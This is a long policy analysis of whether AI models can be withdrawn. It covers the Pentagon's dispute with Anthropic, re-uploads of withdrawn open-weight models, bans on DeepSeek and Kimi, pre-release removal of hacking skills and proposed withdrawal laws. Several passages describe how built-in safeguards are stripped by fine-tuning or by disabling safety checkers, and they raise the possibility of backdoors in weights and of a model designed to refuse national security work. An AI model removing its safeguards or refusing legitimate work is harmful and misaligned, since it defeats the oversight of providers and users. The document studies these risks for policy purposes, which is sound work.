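| First decision | 26 March: suspended the label and both directives | 8 April: left the label in force |
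| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | A final order permanently blocking the measures | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed on 13 October |

Both courts let the Pentagon stop using Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that Lin's final order preserves this freedom. She blocked the wider punishment because she found that officials had imposed it in response to Anthropic's public criticism of them, and without first giving the company a chance to respond. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law.

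The courts disagreed mainly about how far the Pentagon could act on its distrust of Anthropic. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't, and the government had no evidence to the contrary. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it before anyone uses it. From then on, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, it has to supply a new model, which goes through the same tests.

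The government then relied on a different fear, that Anthropic might build its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this for the majority, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Such a tendency could be hard to find by testing. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model, and its main example of refusals came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin has the stronger argument about the evidence. The majority's view is easier to accept as a reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier than as a reason to label Anthropic a threat.

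In June, before either main ruling, the Pentagon reconsidered the label at issue in Washington and kept it, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees that contractors now face more uncertainty (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. In August, the government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold,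 at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The evidence in Lin's court also shows an exception to the provider's usual control over a closed model. Anthropic could stop Fable 5 for everyone in June, but it cannot turn off a Claude Gov model already running on the Pentagon's systems. If Anthropic found a dangerous flaw in that model, it would have to persuade the Pentagon to shut the model down.

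## Publishers that tried to take back open weights

Anthropic can't switch off the Claude models running on the Pentagon's systems, but it knows who has them. A company that publishes a model's weights soon loses track of the copies. Microsoft and Runway each tried to withdraw a model after publishing it, and Google closed one way to access a model but left its weights online. Open-weight models spread mostly through repository hosts, websites that store model files for anyone to download. The largest is Hugging Face.

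### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted the models from Hugging Face and GitHub within hours. In an apology on 16 April, quoted by Android Authority, the team said it was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces abusive or obscene text. Microsoft requires approval from its Deployment Safety Board before any model is published, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot.

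404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to both sites. The upload history of Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* shows that one copy of the largest model was uploaded on 16 April, the day of the apology, so that model was missing from the site for a day at most. The copying was legal because Microsoft had used the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model.

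The cloud company OctoAI had just begun serving WizardLM-2 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept serving it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and noticed a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic. It then asked another company, Vijil, to test the model for toxicity. WizardLM-2 did better than the Mixtral model it was built on, scoring 98.33 out of 100 against 89.46. It did worse only on deliberate attacks, where it failed 2 of 50 prompts.

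OctoAI was selling access to the model, and Microsoft's own test may have been stricter. Still, the result suggests that Microsoft withdrew a fairly harmless model over a procedural lapse. The people who copied it on the first day couldn't have known that, so a dangerous model would have spread just as fast.

More than two years later, in July 2026, Hugging Face counted 9,808 downloads of the same copy in a month. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to over 400 models on many companies' servers, also kept offering the model. OpenRouter's page *WizardLM-2 8x22B* ranked it 240th in weekly use in May 2026, and in October OpenRouter still listed it at 62 cents per million tokens. That is modest use, but most language models from early 2024 now have few users, including those that nobody withdrew. The original was online too briefly to compare its use before and after the withdrawal.

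### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, published in 2022, generates images from written descriptions. Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the index of online images used to train the model, included links to child sexual abuse images. David Thiel, who wrote the report, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion. Fortune (2023) described the aim as making the model disappear "from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

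Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. It called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public, so outside pressure probably contributed to the removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

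A community account on Hugging Face had posted a copy by 7 September, nine days after the removal. When Hugging Face forum user aki0327 later got an error from Runway's old page, a reply pointed to the community copy. Another account posted a copy described on Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page as an "archival re-upload".

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute had counted the original's downloads for the month before the removal. Two later snapshots of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* account page show comparable figures for the community copy.

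| Count taken | Page | Downloads in the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million |
| April 2025 | Community copy | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Community copy | 2.36 million |

Downloads in April 2025 were more than a third below the original's, but the removal caused only part of that fall, perhaps a small part. Other copies existed, and the model was getting old. Many downloads also come from programs that fetch a model automatically each time they start. Deleting Runway's page broke every program that requested the model under its old name, including some whose output nobody was looking at.

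*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reduces this distortion by counting at most one download per user per day. It ranks the models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came first with 2.8% of downloads. "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, and "stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive" came fifth with 1.1%. The paper doesn't identify these two as re-uploads, but the names and dates match. If they are re-uploads, copies of a withdrawn model from 2022 received 3.5% of downloads in total, more than any single new model.

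Runway had published the model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people share copies if they pass on its list of forbidden uses, including exploiting or harming minors. The licence also reserves a right to restrict forbidden use remotely, but nothing in the downloaded files lets Runway do so.

Copies of the model also stayed up on other companies' sites after Runway removed it. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept the original and hundreds of models derived from it, and told IEEE Spectrum that it would act only on evidence of misuse. A year later, the cloud company DeepInfra was still running the model for customers under Runway's name.

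### Gemma in AI Studio

Gemma is a family of open-weight language models from Google. On 31 October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive complaining that Gemma had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*). Its statement, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, didn't mention the senator. Google said that AI Studio's users have to attest that they are developers, but that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended.

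Google kept Gemma available to developers through its API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and left the weights online. It removed Gemma only from AI Studio, where people could use the model without programming or hardware of their own. This was a sensible restriction for the problem Google described, because someone who had been typing questions into a web page was more likely to try another chatbot than to install Gemma at home. But Google published no figures on how many people had used Gemma in AI Studio or what they did after it was removed.

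In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) rejected Google's arguments that such fabrications are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio had reduced the risk enough. Blackburn called Gemma a model "downloaded by more than 200 million people", but that figure probably counts downloads, which far outnumber the people who made them. She was right that the removal did not change the downloaded copies, which could still generate the same false accusations.

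Developers seem to have stayed interested in Gemma after the removal. Google's terms let them modify the models and share the results, except for a list of prohibited uses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the versions others derived from them. Gemma held about 10% of newly derived models from May 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes the removal. By late May 2026, people and programs had downloaded one small Gemma 3 model 36.5 million times from Hugging Face.

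### Why a removal stops at the publisher's own page

APIYI's customers lost Fable 5 because their requests depended on AWS, but a downloaded copy of WizardLM-2 runs without Microsoft. Anyone who has a copy can use it, sell access to it or republish it for new hosts and users, all without Microsoft's involvement. Shevlane warned that a publisher can't take a file back, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it can't make users install a corrected version either. If Microsoft had finished its toxicity test and found a serious fault, it could have offered a repaired model, but people who preferred the faulty one could have kept it.

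Publishers also lose control of the safeguards they release with a model. Runway's files included a safety checker, a separate program for screening the images, but anyone running the model could leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such external tools as trivial to disable. It also cites thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to remove their built-in safeguards.

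A publisher that wanted to remove every copy would also have to find those under other names. One developer took the largest WizardLM-2 apart and merged its components into a smaller model, whose original guardrails may no longer work, according to its page (Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-22b-RP*). Somebody else merged WizardLM-2 with five other models to make its writing less flowery (Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-model_stock*). Both of these models kept WizardLM-2 in their names, but OctoAI's label didn't mention WizardLM.

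A repository host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does compressing the model or converting it to another format. Such conversions are common. Three accounts that repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads in the most recent year that Longpre and colleagues studied. Hugging Face lets uploaders tag their model with the name of its parent, which would help a host trace derived versions, but someone trying to evade a ban could leave the tag out.

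### What repository hosts and clouds can still do

Hugging Face could have deleted the copies of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 but left them up. The publishers' removals therefore show how little one can do alone, but not what would happen if the main repository hosts searched for copies and deleted them.

Hosts have been reluctant to act without a clear legal reason. During an earlier dispute over the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face received a takedown request. It marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal demand before doing more, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) examined incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and found that the industry had developed useful but limited tools, such as licences, access restrictions and automated moderation. Moderation is difficult partly because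 a model can be illegal because of what it contains or harmful because of what people do with it, and a host can't easily tell from the file whether people will use it harmfully.

Civitai provided a better test of delisting by a host in May 2025, when it announced a ban, under pressure from payment processors, on models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Users had been using these models to make pornography without consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported. Advance notice makes a routine retirement bearable for customers, but here it gave users time to copy everything they wanted. Because a second host can undo the first one's ban, hosts would have to act together and with little warning for a ban to work.

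Cloud hosts have more power over large models because these need expensive machines. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 282 gigabytes, more than three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that self-hosting a Mixtral model cost more than using Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro below roughly 1.5 to 2 requests per second. The lower figure is about 130,000 requests a day, far more than any casual user sends. Such a user will almost always rely on a host, which can refuse to offer the model.

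However, a publisher would have to persuade many hosts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied the open models available through AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares hosts and routes requests between them. In late 2025, AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Any one of those 24 could keep DeepSeek available if it had enough capacity.

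### Few models, many copies

Downloads and use are both concentrated on a small number of models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of all downloads. In Li and colleagues' sample, five model families received 87.4% of the requests. A host that wanted to watch the most popular originals would therefore have few to track, but there would be far more copies and derivatives of them. Li and colleagues also found that people keep using old versions after newer ones appear.

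The claim that most people use open models through a host is well supported only for large models. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of these models run on a good laptop. In Longpre and colleagues' data for 2025, which also include image and speech models, the median download was of a model with 406 million parameters. The mean was 20.8 billion because a few users download very large models.

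Figures for downloads and hosted use also suggest that people download small models and rent large ones. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, had 942 million downloads by March 2026, several times as many as DeepSeek. But in June 2025, two large DeepSeek models produced up to 75.6% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers got from its leading open models. Both measures are imperfect, because automated downloads inflate the figures for small models and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all users.

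Nobody has a full count of private copies, but an internet scan gives a rough minimum. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own computer. According to SecurityWeek, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, including home internet connections, and Gemma 2 was among the most common models. At least 201 machines were using instructions written to remove safety guardrails. The total number of private copies is certainly higher, because such a scan misses any computer that doesn't accept outside connections.

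### Does delisting deter anyone?

When people can replace a withdrawn model with an identical copy, the withdrawal reduces harm only if some of them give up looking for it. In April 2025 the main copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had roughly 60% of the original's monthly downloads. If downloads reflect use, the share of use that moved to a substitute (*s* in the formula for a withdrawal's benefit) was probably at least 0.6. The removal could not stop anyone who had saved the file before August 2024 from using it.

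The people who gave up looking for a copy were probably not the dangerous ones. A hobbyist whose old script stopped working may have switched to a newer image model. Someone making abuse images had a stronger reason to find the copy, and finding it took one question on a forum. The claim that open weights make withdrawal useless is therefore close to correct for determined users once copies are in circulation.

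That claim goes too far for casual users. Most people never download a model, and those who used Gemma in AI Studio needed only a browser. Some harmful services also depend on customers like these. IEEE Spectrum's article describes "undressing" services, many of them built on open image generators, that customers find through an ordinary web search and pay for by credit card. Deleting a model from Hugging Face won't stop a service that already has it, but search engines and payment companies can still cut off its customers, most of whom couldn't run the model themselves. Payment processors got Civitai to change its rules, which suggests that this pressure works on businesses, although it also sent 5,000 models to another site.

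Hacking is different, because one skilled person with a private copy can do a lot of damage. Delisting the model would deter beginners but wouldn't stop that person from using their copy. A publisher worried about this has to act before the upload, by testing the model or removing dangerous skills from it. Microsoft required a test before upload, but its researchers forgot to do it.

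## Blocking open-weight models made abroad: DeepSeek and Kimi

Microsoft and Runway tried to withdraw models they had published. A government that objects to a foreign company's open-weight model usually can't make the company even try to withdraw it, so it has to act on someone within its reach, such as an app store, a cloud host or its own staff. Governments have taken such steps against the Chinese company DeepSeek since January 2025. In 2026 the US government considered going much further, after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model.

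### Banning the app while clouds host the weights

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Anyone could use it free through an app and a website that ran on DeepSeek's own servers, or download the weights under a licence with almost no conditions.

On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

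During the same two days, Microsoft added R1 to Azure and GitHub (29 January) and AWS began offering it (30 January). An Italian firm that had lost the app could run the same weights on an American cloud or on its own machines. This didn't defeat the purpose of the Garante's order, which was to stop personal data going to China, because a copy on Azure sends none there. The order would have achieved almost nothing if the Garante had instead been worried about what R1 could help people do.

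South Korea's regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025, also over privacy. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and it returned to app stores about two months later. Taiwan, Australia and Texas barred DeepSeek from government devices. Like an enterprise administrator's switch, these bans protect the employer's data but don't restrict employees' own phones. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company also barred employees from using the DeepSeek app, although Azure was selling access to R1.

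### American rules for the government's own systems

Later American rules cover DeepSeek's models as well as its app. Section 1532 of the annual defence act passed in December 2025 gave the defence secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Pentagon's systems and devices (AGORA's *Guidance and Prohibition on Use of Certain Artificial Intelligence*). The term includes AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, and AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally. Contractors also can't use it when working for defence or intelligence agencies (Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*). The secretary can grant waivers case by case, for purposes such as scientific research (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)).

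On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had. It published the order only in October, 88 days later. The department acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Pentagon also used for its second label on Anthropic. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). An agency therefore can't avoid the ban by buying software that runs the open-weight model R1 on an American cloud.

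The department's published reasons apply more to the app than to the weights. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that they include DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Neither applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. Other risks can come from the weights themselves, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, and officials have raised these about Chinese models in general.

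It may also be hard to tell which products the order covers. DeepSeek published small models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. A supplier could build on one of the Llama models and honestly describe its product as based on Llama.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who can still use the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order, January 2025 | DeepSeek's own service | Anyone, on other companies' servers or their own |
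| Australia's ban, February 2025 | Government staff, on work devices | Everyone else |
| US defence act, December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors in their defence work | Civilian agencies (until July 2026), businesses and the public |
| Homeland Security order, July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Businesses, the public and any agency with an exception |

### The wider ban that Washington put off

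None of these measures stops an American company from offering DeepSeek to the public, though officials have tried several times to write one that would. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and used its supply-chain powers to draft rules against Chinese open models. The White House considered letting American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Two security offices considered publishing a warning. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation blocked all four proposals.

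The ideas came up again after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. This would have been difficult but not impossible in the time available. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks before K3 appeared, excluding the 18 days of the June suspension.

Senior officials then debated sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against these measures. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting, the administration backed off for now and turned to making American models more competitive. The administration's AI framework, a voluntary scheme for working with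 developers, left out open models (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

The companies involved in the dispute had a commercial interest in its outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models and had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google rent those models out. David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, now accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

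A ban on American clouds hosting Kimi K3 would have ended most domestic use of the model, at least until users found a foreign host, because very few Americans could run it at home. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The ban would have done much less to stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, which could afford the hardware or rent it abroad. Uko, in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, doubted that a ban would work, because people can download the weights. That is right for a model that fits on a laptop.

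The government has since tried to limit the computing power that Chinese companies use to train their next models. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing (Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule may slow the development of K3's successors, but it can't affect weights that Moonshot has already published.

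### Kimi in Copilot

GitHub was selling access to Kimi K2.7 Code through Copilot while Washington argued about banning Kimi. K2.7 Code was one of the models that had matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. In early September, GitHub announced that it would remove K2.7 on 2 October and recommended Kimi K3 instead.

After GitHub removed K2.7 from Copilot, the weights stayed public, so a team that had adapted its work to the model could still rent it from another host or run its own copy. By contrast, when Anthropic retires a Claude model, most customers eventually can't get it anywhere.

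A platform decides which models its users see first, which matters a lot when most of them pick from a menu. GitHub could have dropped K2.7 and suggested an American model, but it chose a more capable Chinese one while the White House was accusing that model's maker of theft. If GitHub had removed every Kimi model, many Copilot users would probably have picked the next model on the menu, and developers who particularly wanted Kimi would have gone elsewhere.

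Moonshot keeps a little legal control over K3. It published the weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A publisher can enforce such a licence against a well-known company that openly sells access, but hardly against a private user it doesn't know about.

### Leaving dangerous skills out

A publisher that can't recall its weights can still try to keep dangerous skills out of them before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026, so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. For comparison, it also trained a version that kept this material, and ran both on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, and the last column adds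 the share of tasks each model failed.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 14.3% |

The cuts doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 points out of 57.2). Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than its previous one, probably because breaking into software uses much the same skills as writing and repairing it. If so, a company can delete lessons on attacks and still teach most of what an attacker needs. Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro heavily on programming, and the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test.

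Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro also protect people only if other publishers limit their models too. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. V4.1-Flash came within five points of the version Moonshot kept unreleased, so switching to it recovers about half of what the cuts removed.

Whether a user can restore a missing skill depends on what the publisher removed, and when. If the publisher trained a model to refuse requests about something it had already learned, a modest amount of further training usually undoes the refusal. Methods for erasing knowledge from a finished model have also mostly proved easy to undo. Removing the material from the data before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) filtered hazardous biology out of the data and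 trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models stayed poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of text about it, and they did about as well as ordinary models at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents would not need to retrain them.

Those results don't carry over easily to Kimi, because the researchers used small models and removed a body of facts, whereas hacking is largely a skill. K3.1 Pro also has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out. If so, Moonshot left hacking practice out of the training of a model that had already learned from the same text as K3, and a user with enough hardware could probably supply some of that practice. The expense of retraining such a large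 model may be a better barrier than the missing practice.

Moonshot's release schedule deserves as much attention as the filtering. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own app and API in October and published the weights in early November. For about twelve days it could watch how people used the model and still withdraw it completely, as Anthropic could with Fable 5. Microsoft left no such interval with WizardLM-2. A publisher won't find every problem in twelve days, but waiting that long does it little harm.

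### How long before an open model catches up

Withdrawing a closed model keeps an ability from determined people only until they can download an open model that has it. The lag between closed and open models therefore sets a rough upper limit on how long a withdrawal can be effective. Estimates of that lag vary with the test used to measure it.

| Estimate | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
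| AISI's estimate | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI, a research group, compares the average gap in its index to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives AISI's figures. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. Private questions are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public ones, deliberately or not. But an attacker needs a model with one particular ability, whatever its average performance.

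Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026. An open model of the same general ability would follow by about 9 October if the lag is four months, or between February and April 2027 if it is eight to ten. So even if the government had never let Fable 5 return, the withdrawal would have limited access to that level of ability for only four to ten months. That may be enough time for software companies to find and repair their worst flaws, provided defenders keep access to the model, as Mythos 5's approved users did from 26 June.

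By the same arithmetic, withdrawing a model more than a year after its release does little to keep its abilities from anyone. The old Claude models still running on Bedrock are therefore less worrying as hacking tools. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms unrelated to ability. For example, someone attached to GPT-4o won't see a newer open model as a substitute just because it is better at programming.

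The lag in hacking may have been longer than average, at least in the summer. Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. CAISI measured K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets in building an exploit. That beat every earlier open model but fell well short of the leading American models. Three months later, in October, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's own test, where K3 had scored 33.3%. Moonshot's test isn't comparable with ExploitBench, but a jump of that size suggests that July's estimates for hacking were out of date by November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes.

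The lag also depends partly on what closed providers do. If Chinese laboratories train their models on American models' answers, withdrawing an American model cuts off that source of training data as well as attackers' access, and the next open model may take longer to arrive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT in this way (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). By late November the chip rule and the American laboratories' own measures against copying had left Chinese developers facing a "dire future", in the words of The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If that is right, the lag could grow again in 2027.

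### Do withdrawals push foreign buyers towards open models?

Critics of the June suspension argued that it would backfire abroad. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wrote that foreign governments and businesses had learned that American AI is "a revocable dependency". She called this a gift to Chinese developers, whose open models American authorities cannot recall. If enough buyers came to see American AI this way, each withdrawal would reduce the share of the world's AI that American authorities could withdraw.

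Customers have an incentive to run downloaded models. A hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 lost access to it on 12 June because of a dispute in Washington that didn't involve the hospital. A downloaded model running on the hospital's own machines would have kept working.

There is much less evidence that buyers acted on this incentive. Axios reported that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open models by July, but because the models were cheaper and nearly as good. Sam Bresnick, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), also said the main reasons were cost and the freedom to fine-tune the weights. He thought Washington's "helter-skelter approach" made matters worse but was not the main cause. Senator Cotton, who wanted the Commerce Department to act quickly, likewise urged it to promote cheaper American models for customers who care more about price than ability.

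None of them gives figures for foreign buyers who switched because of the suspension, and such figures would be hard to interpret. Kimi K3 came out about a month after Fable 5 was suspended, so any rise in the use of Chinese models that summer had at least two possible causes. The growth also began earlier, since Alibaba's Qwen models were already hugely popular months before the suspension. The June order probably gave some foreign buyers one more reason to make a switch they were already considering, but an effect that small wouldn't show up in download counts.

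Forrester advised its clients against switching to foreign providers. Its analysts called the instinct "understandable and wrong", because European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments and export rules, and Chinese models carry a greater risk that the state will see the data. They were willing to recommend foreign models as a backup. Their argument is sound for customers who rent a model on a Chinese company's servers, since a different government could then cut off their access. It is weaker for customers who download the weights, because the publisher can't read their prompts or turn off their copy.

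That customer still depends on the publisher for new versions, which may stop coming. In October Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, Chan reported. China, unlike Italy and the United States, has authority over DeepSeek and Moonshot and could stop them from publishing new weights abroad. A foreign customer would keep its copy, but the copy would fall further behind with each new release, and the customer might have to go back to renting a closed model.

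## Laws that give governments the power to withdraw a model

The Commerce Department used export law to stop Fable 5 in June 2026, with no published standard of evidence and no deadline for reviewing its decision.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the withdrawal of a model under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act. In July, US Representative Ted Lieu drafted the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both drafts leave the bill number and committee blank, and neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

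| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Finding required | A withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | A listed kind of incident has already happened | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hearing beforehand | At least 10 working days to respond, except in urgent cases | None | Notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem, except in urgent cases |
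| Time limit | None | None | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| Court | Court of Justice of the EU, which reviews any fine | Appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | District court in Washington, for final orders only |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

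### The EU's power to request a withdrawal

Article 93 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do many kinds of work. The European Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall also covers products that customers already have.

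Withdrawal is the strongest of these measures but has the loosest condition. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern", whereas a request for withdrawal only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect good evidence for a withdrawal, because EU institutions have to act proportionately and a milder measure might have been enough.

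The Commission would normally go through several steps before withdrawing a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers designed for use in sequence: demanding documents, evaluating the model, and requesting measures. Before using them, the Commission's AI Office holds informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a first choice and says the formal powers are for cases in which talking isn't sufficient.

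Under the Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), testers evaluating a model can get as much access as the provider's own employees, including to the weights and the servers that host it. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Anthropic complained in June that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A regulator that has tested the model itself should be able to provide better evidence.

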